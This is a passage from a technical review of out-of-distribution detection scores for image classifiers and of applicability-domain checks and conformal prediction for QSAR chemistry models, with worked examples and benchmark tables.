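A network's features capture only what helped it separate the training classes. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a network to recognise surgical instruments and found that even the best checks were poor at detecting thin smoke in the images. This is probably because background smoke rarely affects which instrument is in view, so the network hardly encodes it.

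### Scores from the outputs

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, s(x) = max_k p_k(x). The user runs the network and rejects the input if the largest probability does not exceed a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed that the score was useful for images, text and speech. The 2016 paper also warned that the probability is misleading when read on its own, because networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers. The score can still rank inputs usefully. Answers with a probability of 0.99 may be wrong far more than 1% of the time but still be right more often than answers with 0.90.

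ODIN, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced, tries to spread the probabilities out in three steps.

1. Divide all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax.
2. Work out how each pixel would have to change to raise the top probability, and move every pixel a small amount ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max_k p_k(x; T)).
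3. Run the network again on x′, with the same temperature, and compare the top probability with a threshold.

The temperature changes how much each logit affects the score. If one input has logits (6, 4, −4) and another has (6, 3, 3), their top probabilities at T = 1 are 0.881 and 0.909. The first looks more unusual because its second-highest logit is closer to its highest. At T = 1,000 the top probabilities are 0.3347 and 0.3340, so the second looks more unusual. At a high temperature, the score depends on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits, which is 4 for the first input and 2 for the second. Step 2 helps because the change in the pixels tends to raise the score of inside images more than that of outside ones, according to *Generalized ODIN* (2020).

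ODIN's early results depended on favorable tuning. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and chose the best on a validation set. The original method tried 21 values of ε on an equal mix of inside and outside images, and repeated the search for every outside dataset in the test. A user who doesn't know what the unusual inputs will look like can't run this search, so *Generalized ODIN* changed it to need no outside images.

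The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the logits directly:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

Lower energy means a more familiar input. The following two inputs show how it differs from the maximum softmax probability.

| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | −6.0 |
| (11, 6, 5) | 0.991 | −11.0 |

The second set of logits is the first with 5 added to each. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities don't change and the two inputs are equally familiar by top probability. ODIN's temperature would not separate them either, because dividing by T leaves the differences the same for both inputs. The first input is clearly more unusual by energy. The paper compares two real images, one from the training distribution and one a photograph of a house number. Their top probabilities were 1.0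 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The maximum softmax probability and the energy score are related by log max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + max_k f_k(x), where f_k(x) are the logits. Familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy than unfamiliar ones, so adding the two terms cancels much of the difference that could be used to tell the images apart.

Energy has a weakness too, because ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so any link between a high level and a familiar input is a by-product. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes also get systematically larger logits than others, whatever the image shows. It subtracts each class's average logit over inside data before computing the energy. The maximum logit is a simpler, related score that takes the largest f_k(x). For the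 two inputs in the table it would be 6 and 11, almost exactly the energies with their signs reversed.

### Scores from the features

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to features instead of descriptors, with a separate centre for each class.

1. Run the training images through the network and compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c.
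2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, from the deviations around those means.
3. For a new image, find the class whose mean is closest in Mahalanobis distance.
4. Change the pixels slightly so that the image moves towards that class, much as ODIN does.
5. Compute the score M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c). A strongly negative value means an unusual input.

Using a separate centre for each class avoids the problem that leverage had with two clusters of training data. If one class has its centre at 1 and another at 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, an input at 5.5 lies nine standard deviations from both and scores −81. The method still assumes that every class forms a cloud of the same shape. The paper also computed the score at several layers of the network and combined the results with a logistic regression, a simple classifier that needs examples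 of outside inputs to learn how much weight to give each layer.

A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian distribution to all classes together and subtracts the squared distance to its centre from the squared distance to each class centre. This removes the contribution of directions in which training images vary regardless of class.

Nearest-neighbour checks assume no particular shape for the distribution of training features. The usual version scales each feature vector h to length 1, z = h/‖h‖, so that only its direction matters. It then measures the distance from the new image's z to the k-th nearest z among the training images.

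The features can come from a different network than the one that makes the prediction. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) used separate networks to compute features for every ImageNet-1K training image, and accepted a prediction if at least N training images lay within a distance L of the new one. They chose N and L on labelled images from a newer collection, ImageNet-V2, and tested the rule on other images from it. They scored the rule 0 if the accepted predictions were no more accurate than all predictions together, and 1 if every accepted prediction was right. For a classifier with an accuracy of 69.6%, the same rule scored 0.45 with features from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and 0.19 with features from the small network MobileNet-V2. Combining several feature networks gave 0.36, lower than with DINOv2 alone.

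### A hybrid of the two

The final layer of a classifier discards information because its weight matrix W ignores some directions in feature space. Two images can therefore have quite different features and the same logits. ViM (virtual-logit matching) recovers some of this information.

1. Compute the covariance of the training features and find the directions in which they vary least.
2. Project a new image's features onto those directions and measure the length r(x) of the result. Training images have little there, so a large r(x) is unusual. Used alone, r(x) is a score called Residual.
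3. Multiply r(x) by a constant α that brings it to the scale of the logits. The product acts as the logit of an extra class, "none of the above".
4. Add the energy: ViM(x) = αr(x) + E(x). A higher value means a more unusual input.

Suppose the input with logits (11, 6, 5) has a virtual logit αr(x) of 12, and the one with (6, 1, 0) has a virtual logit of 3. ViM then scores them 1.0 and −3.0. In a softmax that includes the extra class, "none of the above" would get a probability of 73% for the first and 5% for the second. Energy alone ranked them the other way round. (Li and colleagues argue that logit and feature scores alike answer the wrong question, since neither an uncertain answer nor unusual features make an input foreign.)

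### Training with known outliers

A developer who can retrain the network may show it examples of what to reject. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

L = average over inside images of −log p_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x).

Here y is the correct class, K the number of classes and λ the weight of the new term. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K, so a ten-class network learns to assign 0.1 to each class when the input is an outlier. After training, the user applies the maximum softmax probability as before.

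The energy score has a version of this too. Training pushes the energy of inside images down towards a level m_in and that of outliers up towards a higher level m_out. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) worked out what a perfectly trained network would then compute. If p(i|x) is the probability that x came from the inside images and not from the outliers, then

−E(x) = p(i|x) · (m_out − m_in) − m_out.

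With m_in = −25 and m_out = −5, an input that certainly came from the inside images has an energy of −25, one that is certainly an outlier has −5, and one equally likely to be either has −15. The energy therefore ranks inputs exactly as a two-way classifier between the inside images and the chosen outliers would. Training does not determine how such a classifier scores an image unlike either collection.

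*OpenOOD v1.5*, the benchmark that provides most of the later figures in this section, shows the consequence. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it took outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of its test sets. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.883 on near-OOD images, against 0.811 for the best method without outliers. Some of those test images came from Tiny ImageNet, a small-picture version of ImageNet, and so resembled the training outliers. On far-OOD images, outlier exposure reached 0.814, while a method that uses no outliers and trains the network to recognise rotated pictures reached 0.884. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC (0.848), but its far-OOD AUROC of 0.890 was below the 0.901 of the plain maximum softmax probability. It lowered classification accuracy by about half a percentage point. Outliers are therefore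 worth collecting when the developer can predict what kind of foreign input the model will receive.

### Density models

A check can also use the probability density of the images themselves. A generative model, such as a normalising flow, estimates the density p(x) of each image, and the check rejects images with low density. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues found that this can fail badly. A model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images.

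A simple example shows how this can happen. A small colour photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If a model treats them as independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant. For a typical training image, ‖x‖² is about 3,072, so the first term is about −1,536. For foreign images with the same mean but half the standard deviation, ‖x‖² is about 768, so the term is about −384. The foreign images therefore get a density about e^1,152 times higher, although the model would practically never generate one. The density is highest at the centre, but the centre occupies so little of a 3,072-dimensional space that almost no training image lies near it. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their result, that house-number pictures have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less.

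A check could reject unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. That would catch the foreign images in this example, but not others whose density falls in the usual range. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out generative methods on the grounds that nobody has shown them to work at the scale of ImageNet and that they generally do worse than scores from classifiers. The Mahalanobis score is also a kind of density estimate, since it fits a normal distribution to each class, but it works on features, where training has already removed much of the variation unrelated to the classes.

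### OpenOOD v1.5

Researchers used to choose their own outside images for testing, and some tuned their methods' settings on the test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* tested about 40 methods under the same rules. It trained three networks per method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class ImageNet, and used existing networks for the full ImageNet-1K. It removed outside images that showed known classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet. For tuning, it set aside outside images whose classes don't occur in the test. The table gives the AUROC for near and far OOD images with eight post-hoc scores. ASH, the most recent of them, removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing the logits.

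| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-1K near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 / 0.880 | 0.799 / 0.793 | 0.748 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
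| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 / 0.935 | 0.750 / 0.817 | 0.721 / 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.782 / 0.957 |

The top score varies across the six columns, with five different scores taking first place in at least one. ASH is the best on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest score in the table, beats ODIN on near-OOD images in all three datasets and is within about 0.02 of ASH on the hardest test. For near-OOD images on ImageNet-1K, the plain Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance, while the relative version ranks second of the eight scores. Small gaps mean little, because ODIN's result on CIFAR-10 varied by nearly 0.02 between training runs and the ImageNet-1K figures come from a single network.

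On ImageNet-1K, near-OOD images are harder to detect than far-OOD images by definition. Its thousand classes are too varied for outside datasets to be sorted by similarity of content, so the benchmark sorted them by how hard they were to detect. For the CIFAR datasets it sorted them by content, so the gap between near and far is a real finding there, but it has exceptions. On CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and energy all did slightly worse on far images than on near ones.

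How a network is trained can matter as much as which score is used. With AugMix, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of its images, ASH's near-OOD figure on ImageNet-1K rose from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest in the benchmark. The full-spectrum test counts blurred or restyled pictures of known classes as inside the domain, but current detectors tend to reject them. On this test, the near-OOD figure for the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and the figures for most other scores also fell by more than 0.10.

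Progress since 2016 has been slow. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) proposed a score based on how sharply the energy curves around an image's features in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and compared it with the published *OpenOOD v1.5* results. The average AUROC over the four datasets was 0.844 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.862 for nearest neighbours and 0.879 for the best version of the new score. When they tuned the new score only on in-domain images, no version beat the best older method, which scored 0.863.

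*OpenOOD v1.5* counts outside images as positives, so its false positive rate is the share of inside images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the outside ones. This rate averaged 49% for the maximum softmax probability, 42% for ViM and 40% for the best new version.

### Medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc methods on three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue samples, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Their near-OOD images included other tumour types, other instruments and brains with strokes. The next table compares the methods' near-OOD ranks on ImageNet-1K, worked out from the *OpenOOD v1.5* results, with their ranks on the medical tasks.

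| Score | ImageNet-1K rank (of 19) | Medical rank (of 24) | Medical AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 19 | 1 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 14 | 2 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 17 | 4 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 15 | 5 | 0.716 |
| ASH | 1 | 12 | 0.576 |
| ODIN | 10 | 15 | 0.542 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 | 17 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 8 | 22 | 0.488 |

The order is almost reversed, and energy does slightly worse than chance. One reason is that the networks' confidence was often higher on foreign images than on familiar ones. The instrument classifier's "grasper" labels had an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on pictures of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The features of those pictures clustered near the grasper class, which seems to have been the default for unfamiliar tools.

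Gutbrod and colleagues themselves call the results of the winning method, the Mahalanobis score over several layers, potentially misleading. The score includes early layers, which respond to colours and edges, and these change with the scanner or the staining of a sample. It separated the tissue images almost perfectly when the species, cell type and scanner all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type did. They also cite earlier work in which simple checks on pixel intensities, which reveal little about what an image shows but can indicate which machine took it, rivalled checks on deep layers.

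The winning score probably also benefited from tuning, because it learns its layer weights from outside examples and the benchmark took its tuning images from the same near-OOD datasets as its test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* used different classes for tuning and testing. The familiar test sets were also small, with 251, 427 and 181 images, according to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*. Features still did better than outputs when the supplement averaged all methods of each type. Methods that used only features had mean AUROCs of 0.66, 0.71 and 0.92 on the three tasks, against 0.56, 0.49 and 0.52 for those that used only outputs.

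The reason features work better here is uncertain. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than everyday photographs and fall into fewer classes, so their features form more compact groups.

### Matching the score to the network

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025, revised May 2026), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether properties of the trained network explain such reversals. They compared 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. They used four image collections and three training methods, and sorted the outside datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a separate network for images and text. For each test, they looked for the group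 of leading scores whose performance did not differ significantly. Their measures add up the errors among accepted predictions as the share accepted grows, so the results are not comparable with AUROCs.

| Task | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong answers on familiar images | Scores from probabilities | Scores from probabilities |
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent leader |
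| Middle | Feature geometry, energy | Reconstruction error of the features |
| Far | Feature geometry | Residual, ViM and a likelihood-based output score |

"Feature geometry" covers scores that measure, for example, how well an image's features line up with a class or how far they lie from the boundary between classes. The training method also changed which scores ranked highest. When VGG-13 was trained with a method that lets the network abstain from answering, the Mahalanobis distance and Residual joined the leading group for far images.

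The comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because only the transformer was pretrained. *OpenOOD v1.5* separates them better, because its ImageNet-1K networks were all trained on the same images. ASH did much worse on transformers than on a convolutional network, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better on transformers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace these differences to how tightly the features of each class cluster around their mean and how closely those means align with the final layer's weights. Scores that compare an image with class centres or boundaries did well when both clustering and alignment were strong, while reconstruction and gradient scores did better when they were weak. Rescaling the features can also help on one dataset and hurt on another. Park and colleagues rescaled all feature vectors to the same length before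 applying ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values. This raised ReAct's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.881 to 0.623 on the 200-class ImageNet, because vector length helped to identify foreign images there.

If such measurements predict which scores will work, a developer could choose one without collecting outside images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on their VGG-13 results and applied it to another convolutional network, ResNet-18, where it produced shortlists of about four to six scores. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 20 than any single fixed choice did, and cut the shortfall by 51% for near images and 84% for far ones. This comparison favours the shortlist, which has several chances to include a good score, while a fixed choice has only one. To find the best score on the list, a developer would still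 need examples of the inputs that the check should reject.

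## Whether uncertainty estimates can replace the check

If a model's stated uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, the user can act on it directly without defining a domain boundary, so a separate domain check might seem unnecessary. Eklund, Norinder and colleagues (2012) made this case for chemistry in *Application of Conformal Prediction in QSAR*. They asked what it means for a compound to lie outside the domain "by a certain amount according to a certain measure", and offered instead a prediction interval, which is a range that contains the true value with a stated confidence, such as 95%. *Predicting Off-Target Binding Profiles With Confidence Using Conformal Prediction* likewise treats the size of such a range as an alternative to the applicability domain.

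*Beyond Heuristics* (Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of what an uncertainty estimate can add. Both use VEGA, a collection of QSAR models that gives each prediction a domain index from 0 (outside) to 1 (inside). The herbicide trifluralin had an index of 1 for a model that predicts the highest dose that doesn't harm the liver. But the upper end of the 90% interval was about 250 times the lower end, which makes the prediction nearly useless. Another compound, 2,3,4-trichloroaniline, had an index of 0. The model put it in the class most toxic to fish, but it belongs in the second. The 90% prediction set, which lists every class that the method can't rule out, contained both. A strict domain check would have rejected the prediction, but an assessor could still have treated the compound as hazardous, because both classes mean that it is toxic below 10 mg per litre.

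Hanser (2018) takes the opposing position in *Applicability Domain*, a talk on a framework that he and his colleagues had published two years earlier. He splits the check into three questions and stops at the first "no".

1. Does the model apply to this compound? The model's designer sets the limits. The compound might be a polymer when the model covers only small molecules, or it might contain a group of atoms that never occurred in training.
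2. Is the prediction reliable enough here? The user sets the limits, by looking at how close the nearest training compounds are, how good their measurements are and how well the model predicted them.
3. Is the answer clear enough to act on? Again the user decides, for instance by looking at whether the trees of a random forest agree.

An uncertainty estimate mainly addresses the third question, and it can mislead a user who has skipped the first. Suppose no training molecule contains a boronic acid group, one of Hanser's examples. A decision tree can split only on fragments that some training molecules have and others lack, so no tree can split on this group. All the trees may give the same prediction for a new boronic acid, even if the group determines its activity.

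### Noise and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has seen too little data of the right kind (epistemic uncertainty). If three measurements of the same compound give 5.6, 6.0 and 6.4, no model can reliably predict the next one to within 0.1, however many other compounds it trains on. But epistemic uncertainty shrinks when the modeller adds similar compounds to the training set. A distance check responds only to epistemic uncertainty, so it would miss the noisy region in Sushko's artificial data, where training inputs were plentiful.

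A deep ensemble estimates both the noise in the data and the lack of knowledge. The modeller trains several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and each network outputs a prediction and a noise variance. The average of the noise variances estimates the noise, and the variance among the predictions estimates the lack of knowledge. Their sum is the total variance.

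| | Molecule A | Molecule B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of five networks | 5.8, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1, 6.1 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.0, 6.5, 7.5 |
| Average noise variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance among predictions | 0.012 | 1.0 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.51 | 1.12 |

Nearly all the uncertainty for molecule A comes from noise, so more training data would hardly help, whereas most of the uncertainty for molecule B comes from lack of knowledge.

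Dropout sampling gets a similar estimate from one network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. All the units are normally on during prediction, but in dropout sampling the user keeps switching units off at random, runs the same input perhaps 50 times and uses the variance of the answers as the estimate. This avoids training several networks, although each prediction still takes many runs.

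Both methods measure disagreement, which can be small even where every member is wrong. The members share their training data and usually their design, so they may extrapolate in the same way. For example, five straight lines through the origin, each fitted to a different sample of the sine curve between x = −1 and x = 1, might have slopes from 0.89 to 0.92. At x = 3, they predict values between 2.67 and 2.76, but the true value is 0.14. The predictions differ by less than 0.1, yet all are wrong by more than 2.5 because a straight line can't follow the curve that far.

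Random forests have a related weakness. When a descriptor exceeds its largest training value, each tree keeps making the prediction it makes at that value, so the trees' disagreement stops growing as the input moves farther from the data. Disagreement ranked first in the comparisons by Khurshid and colleagues and by Trinh and colleagues, but most of their test inputs resembled the training data, so the comparisons did little to test for this weakness.

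### Conformal prediction

Neither method guarantees that its stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. Conformal prediction provides this guarantee under one assumption, because it sets the width of its intervals using errors the model has already made. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

1. Set aside 99 molecules with known values as a calibration set, and train the model on the rest.
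2. Predict the 99 molecules and compute the size of each error, |y − ŷ|, where y is the true value and ŷ the prediction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For an interval coverage of 90%, take the 90th smallest error. In general, with n calibration errors and a target of 1 − α, take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
5. For a new molecule, report the prediction plus or minus that error. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 and the prediction is 6.0, the interval runs from 5.2 to 6.8.

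The guarantee holds because, if the new molecule is of the same kind as the 99 calibration molecules, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error is therefore 90 in 100. With only eight calibration errors, the interval would have to be infinitely wide, because the rule would require the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist.

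This argument holds even for a bad model, which has large calibration errors and so gets wide intervals. For example, Jeliazkova and colleagues report that the 90% intervals for VEGA's melting-point model were 159 °C wide on average.

The basic method gives every molecule an interval of the same width. An adaptive version divides each calibration molecule's error by an estimate of that molecule's difficulty, σ̂(x). It then multiplies the chosen scaled error by the new molecule's difficulty estimate. If the 90th smallest scaled error is 1.6, a molecule with a difficulty of 0.5 gets an interval of ±0.8 and one with a difficulty of 1.5 gets ±2.4. The difficulty estimate can be the disagreement of an ensemble, the distance to the nearest training molecules or the leverage, so Eklund and colleagues regard the usual domain measures as special cases of the scores that conformal prediction uses,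 and think the older checks lacked only a calibration step.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new molecules are drug-like and 100 are industrial pollutants. If the intervals contain the true value for 95% of the drug-like molecules and 45% of the pollutants, overall coverage is exactly 90%. A user who relied on that figure for pollutants would be badly misled.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a compound is toxic, Venn-ABERS prediction turns a classifier's raw scores into calibrated probabilities. It adds the new compound to the calibration set twice, once labelled toxic and once labelled non-toxic. Each time, it fits a step function from scores to probabilities that never falls as the score rises. Suppose nine calibration compounds form one step with the new compound, and six are toxic. The first fit gives a probability of p₁ = 7/10 and the second gives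 p₀ = 6/10. *CPSign* (Arvidsson McShane, Norinder and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of the two is the right probability, but nobody knows which. The user can merge them into p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.64 here. The two probabilities are closer together when the step contains more calibration compounds.

### When the new data differ

These guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every order in which the calibration and new data could have arrived is equally likely. If the data shift, the guarantee no longer holds, because the new error is no longer equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If errors are normally distributed and typically twice as large on the new molecules, a fixed-width 90% interval contains only 59% of the true values.

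When errors double on a new kind of molecule, an adaptive interval keeps its coverage if its difficulty estimate also doubles. But the calibration set contains few or no such molecules, so the modeller lacks the errors needed to test whether the estimate rises enough. If the estimate comes from an ensemble whose members extrapolate alike, it may hardly rise.

Eklund and colleagues ran into this problem in the paper that recommended conformal prediction to chemists. They tested it on the newest compounds in three datasets from the drug maker AstraZeneca. In the two larger datasets, 17% and 14% of the true values fell outside intervals that should have missed only 5%. A second difficulty estimate, which grew exponentially with distance and with the scatter of the neighbours' values, cut the misses to 4.0% and 5.7%. But some of its intervals were so wide that the average widths were 450 million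 and 480 units, for properties that ranged from 0 to 5.4. The median widths were 1.0 and 0.7. *A methodology to correctly assess the applicability domain of cell membrane permeability predictors for cyclic peptides* also used conformal prediction, and found that models that did well on compounds like their training data could do worse in other parts of chemical space.

Jeliazkova and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that for compounds with a low domain index, VEGA's 90% intervals still contained 88.8% of the true values. This figure pools training and test compounds, and models usually make smaller errors on compounds they were trained on, so coverage is probably lower for new compounds. They also applied the intervals to about 500,000 chemicals in a US Environmental Protection Agency inventory. The average interval spanned 47% of the range of the training values where the index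 was below 0.5, and 26% where it was above 0.85. The intervals were wider where the index was low, as they should be, but we can't tell whether they were wide enough without measured values for these chemicals. Across 52 endpoints in VEGA's own data, the median rank correlation between index and width was only −0.33, so many compounds with a low index must have had intervals of ordinary width.

Weighted conformal prediction partly corrects for a change in the mix of molecules by giving more weight to calibration errors from the kinds that are more common in the new data. Suppose half the calibration molecules are familiar, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half are difficult, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 2. The 90% interval is then ±1.6. If nine in ten of the new molecules are difficult, that interval contains only 82% of the true values. Counting each difficult error 0.9/0.5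 = 1.8 times and each familiar one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times widens the interval to ±1.78, which restores 90% coverage.

To compute the weights, the modeller must know how common each kind of input is in the new data relative to the calibration data. The relation between inputs and answers must also stay the same, so the method handles covariate shift but not concept drift. If the calibration set contains no molecules of some new type, there are no errors for that type to reweight.

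In practice, modellers have to estimate the weights from a batch of new structures. Laghuvarapu and colleagues tried something similar for chemical classification. They found that it may restore only part of the lost coverage, because the available structures are often too few to describe the shift, according to Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*. The modeller also has to recalibrate for every new collection of molecules. Other chemists have replaced the calibration set with recently tested compounds, which restored some or all of the coverage on some datasets, but someone has to measure those compounds first.

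### Testing the check on uncertainty estimates

Hosni and colleagues, of the University of Sheffield and the agrochemical company Syngenta, asked whether a simple domain check can find the compounds for which uncertainty estimates fail. An estimate fails when it no longer matches the size of the prediction error. If the error and the uncertainty interval both double, the estimate is still reliable.

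They used random forests throughout, with conformal intervals for numerical properties and Venn-ABERS probabilities for yes-or-no properties. The intervals had a target coverage of 68%, which for normally distributed errors corresponds to one standard deviation on either side. Their domain check used only chemical structures. It applied the nearest-neighbour z-score rule, with a 5% cutoff, to the average Tanimoto distance to the three nearest training compounds.

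The public data covered 24 classification tasks and 21 regression tasks. Twelve of the classification tasks came from the Tox21 toxicity programme, and all the other tasks came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds. Syngenta added about 5,000 compounds labelled by whether their half-life in soil is above or below 100 days, and about 22,000 with a measured logP, which describes how a compound divides between oil and water.

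For the public data, they compared random test sets with harder ones. For classification, the harder sets contained compounds that became available later than the training data. For regression, they held out whole clusters of similar molecules, so no test molecule had a close relative in the training data. For the Syngenta data, they repeatedly trained on everything measured up to a certain date and tested on the next batch, much as a company would use such a model.

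Their example for COX-2, an enzyme that many painkillers block, shows what a cluster split does.

| | Random fold | Cluster fold |
|---|---|---|
| R² (share of variation explained) | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Root mean square error | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Average interval width | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Interval coverage (target 68%) | 69% | 61% |

The intervals were only 10% wider for the less familiar molecules, while the typical error was 26% larger. Their width depended on how much the predictions of the forest's trees differed, and that spread need not grow as fast as the error.

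The next table shows how often the check worked on the harder tests. Hosni and colleagues used several measures of quality, which gave different percentages, so the table gives the range. Each percentage is the share of tasks, or of time points for Syngenta, in which the measure was better inside the domain than outside. "Significant" means that the difference was also statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

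| Test data | Uncertainty estimates better inside | Better and significant | Predictions better inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL classification, later compounds | 25–92% | 0–50% | 67–83% |
| Tox21 classification, later compounds | 67–100% | 0% | 25–100% |
| ChEMBL regression, new clusters | 60–95% | 0–20% | 85–100% |
| Syngenta soil half-life, later compounds | 75–100% | 0% | 0–75% |
| Syngenta logP, later compounds | 50–100% | 0–100% | 100% |

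The differences were usually in the expected direction, but often either they or the groups were too small to rule out chance. The significant regression results also need careful interpretation, because the 20% and the 100% both refer to interval width. Narrower intervals inside the domain show that interval width reflects familiarity, as it should, but they don't show that the intervals outside the domain are wrong. Interval coverage differed significantly in none of the ChEMBL regression tasks and at one of the four logP time points.

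For logP, coverage inside the domain exceeded the 68% target at two of the four time points and came very close at a third, while coverage outside the domain never reached the target. In the ChEMBL regression tasks, coverage was lower outside the domain in 75% of cases. No task reached 68% inside the domain, although several came close. The check therefore removed some, but not all, of the compounds whose intervals were too narrow.

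In other cases it didn't help. On the latest ChEMBL classification compounds, the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was smaller inside the domain for only three of the 12 targets. Some of this may be noise, because the check put most of these compounds outside the domain, leaving few inside to estimate frequencies from. The choice of measure also matters, because the typical gap can miss damage from a shift to later compounds. For one ChEMBL target, moving from random to later compounds cut the R² between stated and observed probabilities from 0.90 to 0.17, while the typical gap stayed at 0.12.

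In 6.8% of the significant differences, the result was worse inside the domain than outside, which Hosni and colleagues attribute to chance. They chose this domain check after comparing several on 11 of the public datasets, including the harder tests, so its results may be slightly too favorable.

The check rejected only 2–4% of compounds in the later Tox21 sets. That was between 4 and 20 compounds per test, too few for a reliable comparison. In the later ChEMBL classification sets it rejected 57–96%, so a company that ignored every prediction outside the domain would lose most of its predictions there.

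Hosni and colleagues nevertheless suggest basing decisions only on predictions and uncertainty estimates inside the domain, and treating anything outside it as having maximum uncertainty. Jeliazkova and colleagues criticize domain flags but also call domain checks and uncertainty estimates complementary, and the modelling software *ProQSAR* reports both a domain verdict and a conformal interval for each compound. The trifluralin example shows why a compound that passes the check still needs an interval. The check requires only the new compound's structure, so a chemist can run it before anyone has measured a compound of that kind.

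## Inputs that the checks misjudge

A check that looks only at a compound's structure depends on similar compounds behaving alike. When they don't, it accepts predictions that are badly wrong. It also rejects good predictions for compounds unlike those in the training data.

### Familiar inputs with wrong answers

*Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2023) shows two molecules that inhibit factor Xa, a blood-clotting enzyme targeted by blood-thinning drugs. The molecules differ only in a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom), and the one with the group is almost a thousand times as potent. Chemists call such a pair an activity cliff. A small change can have this effect if it makes the molecule take a different shape or bind in a different place.

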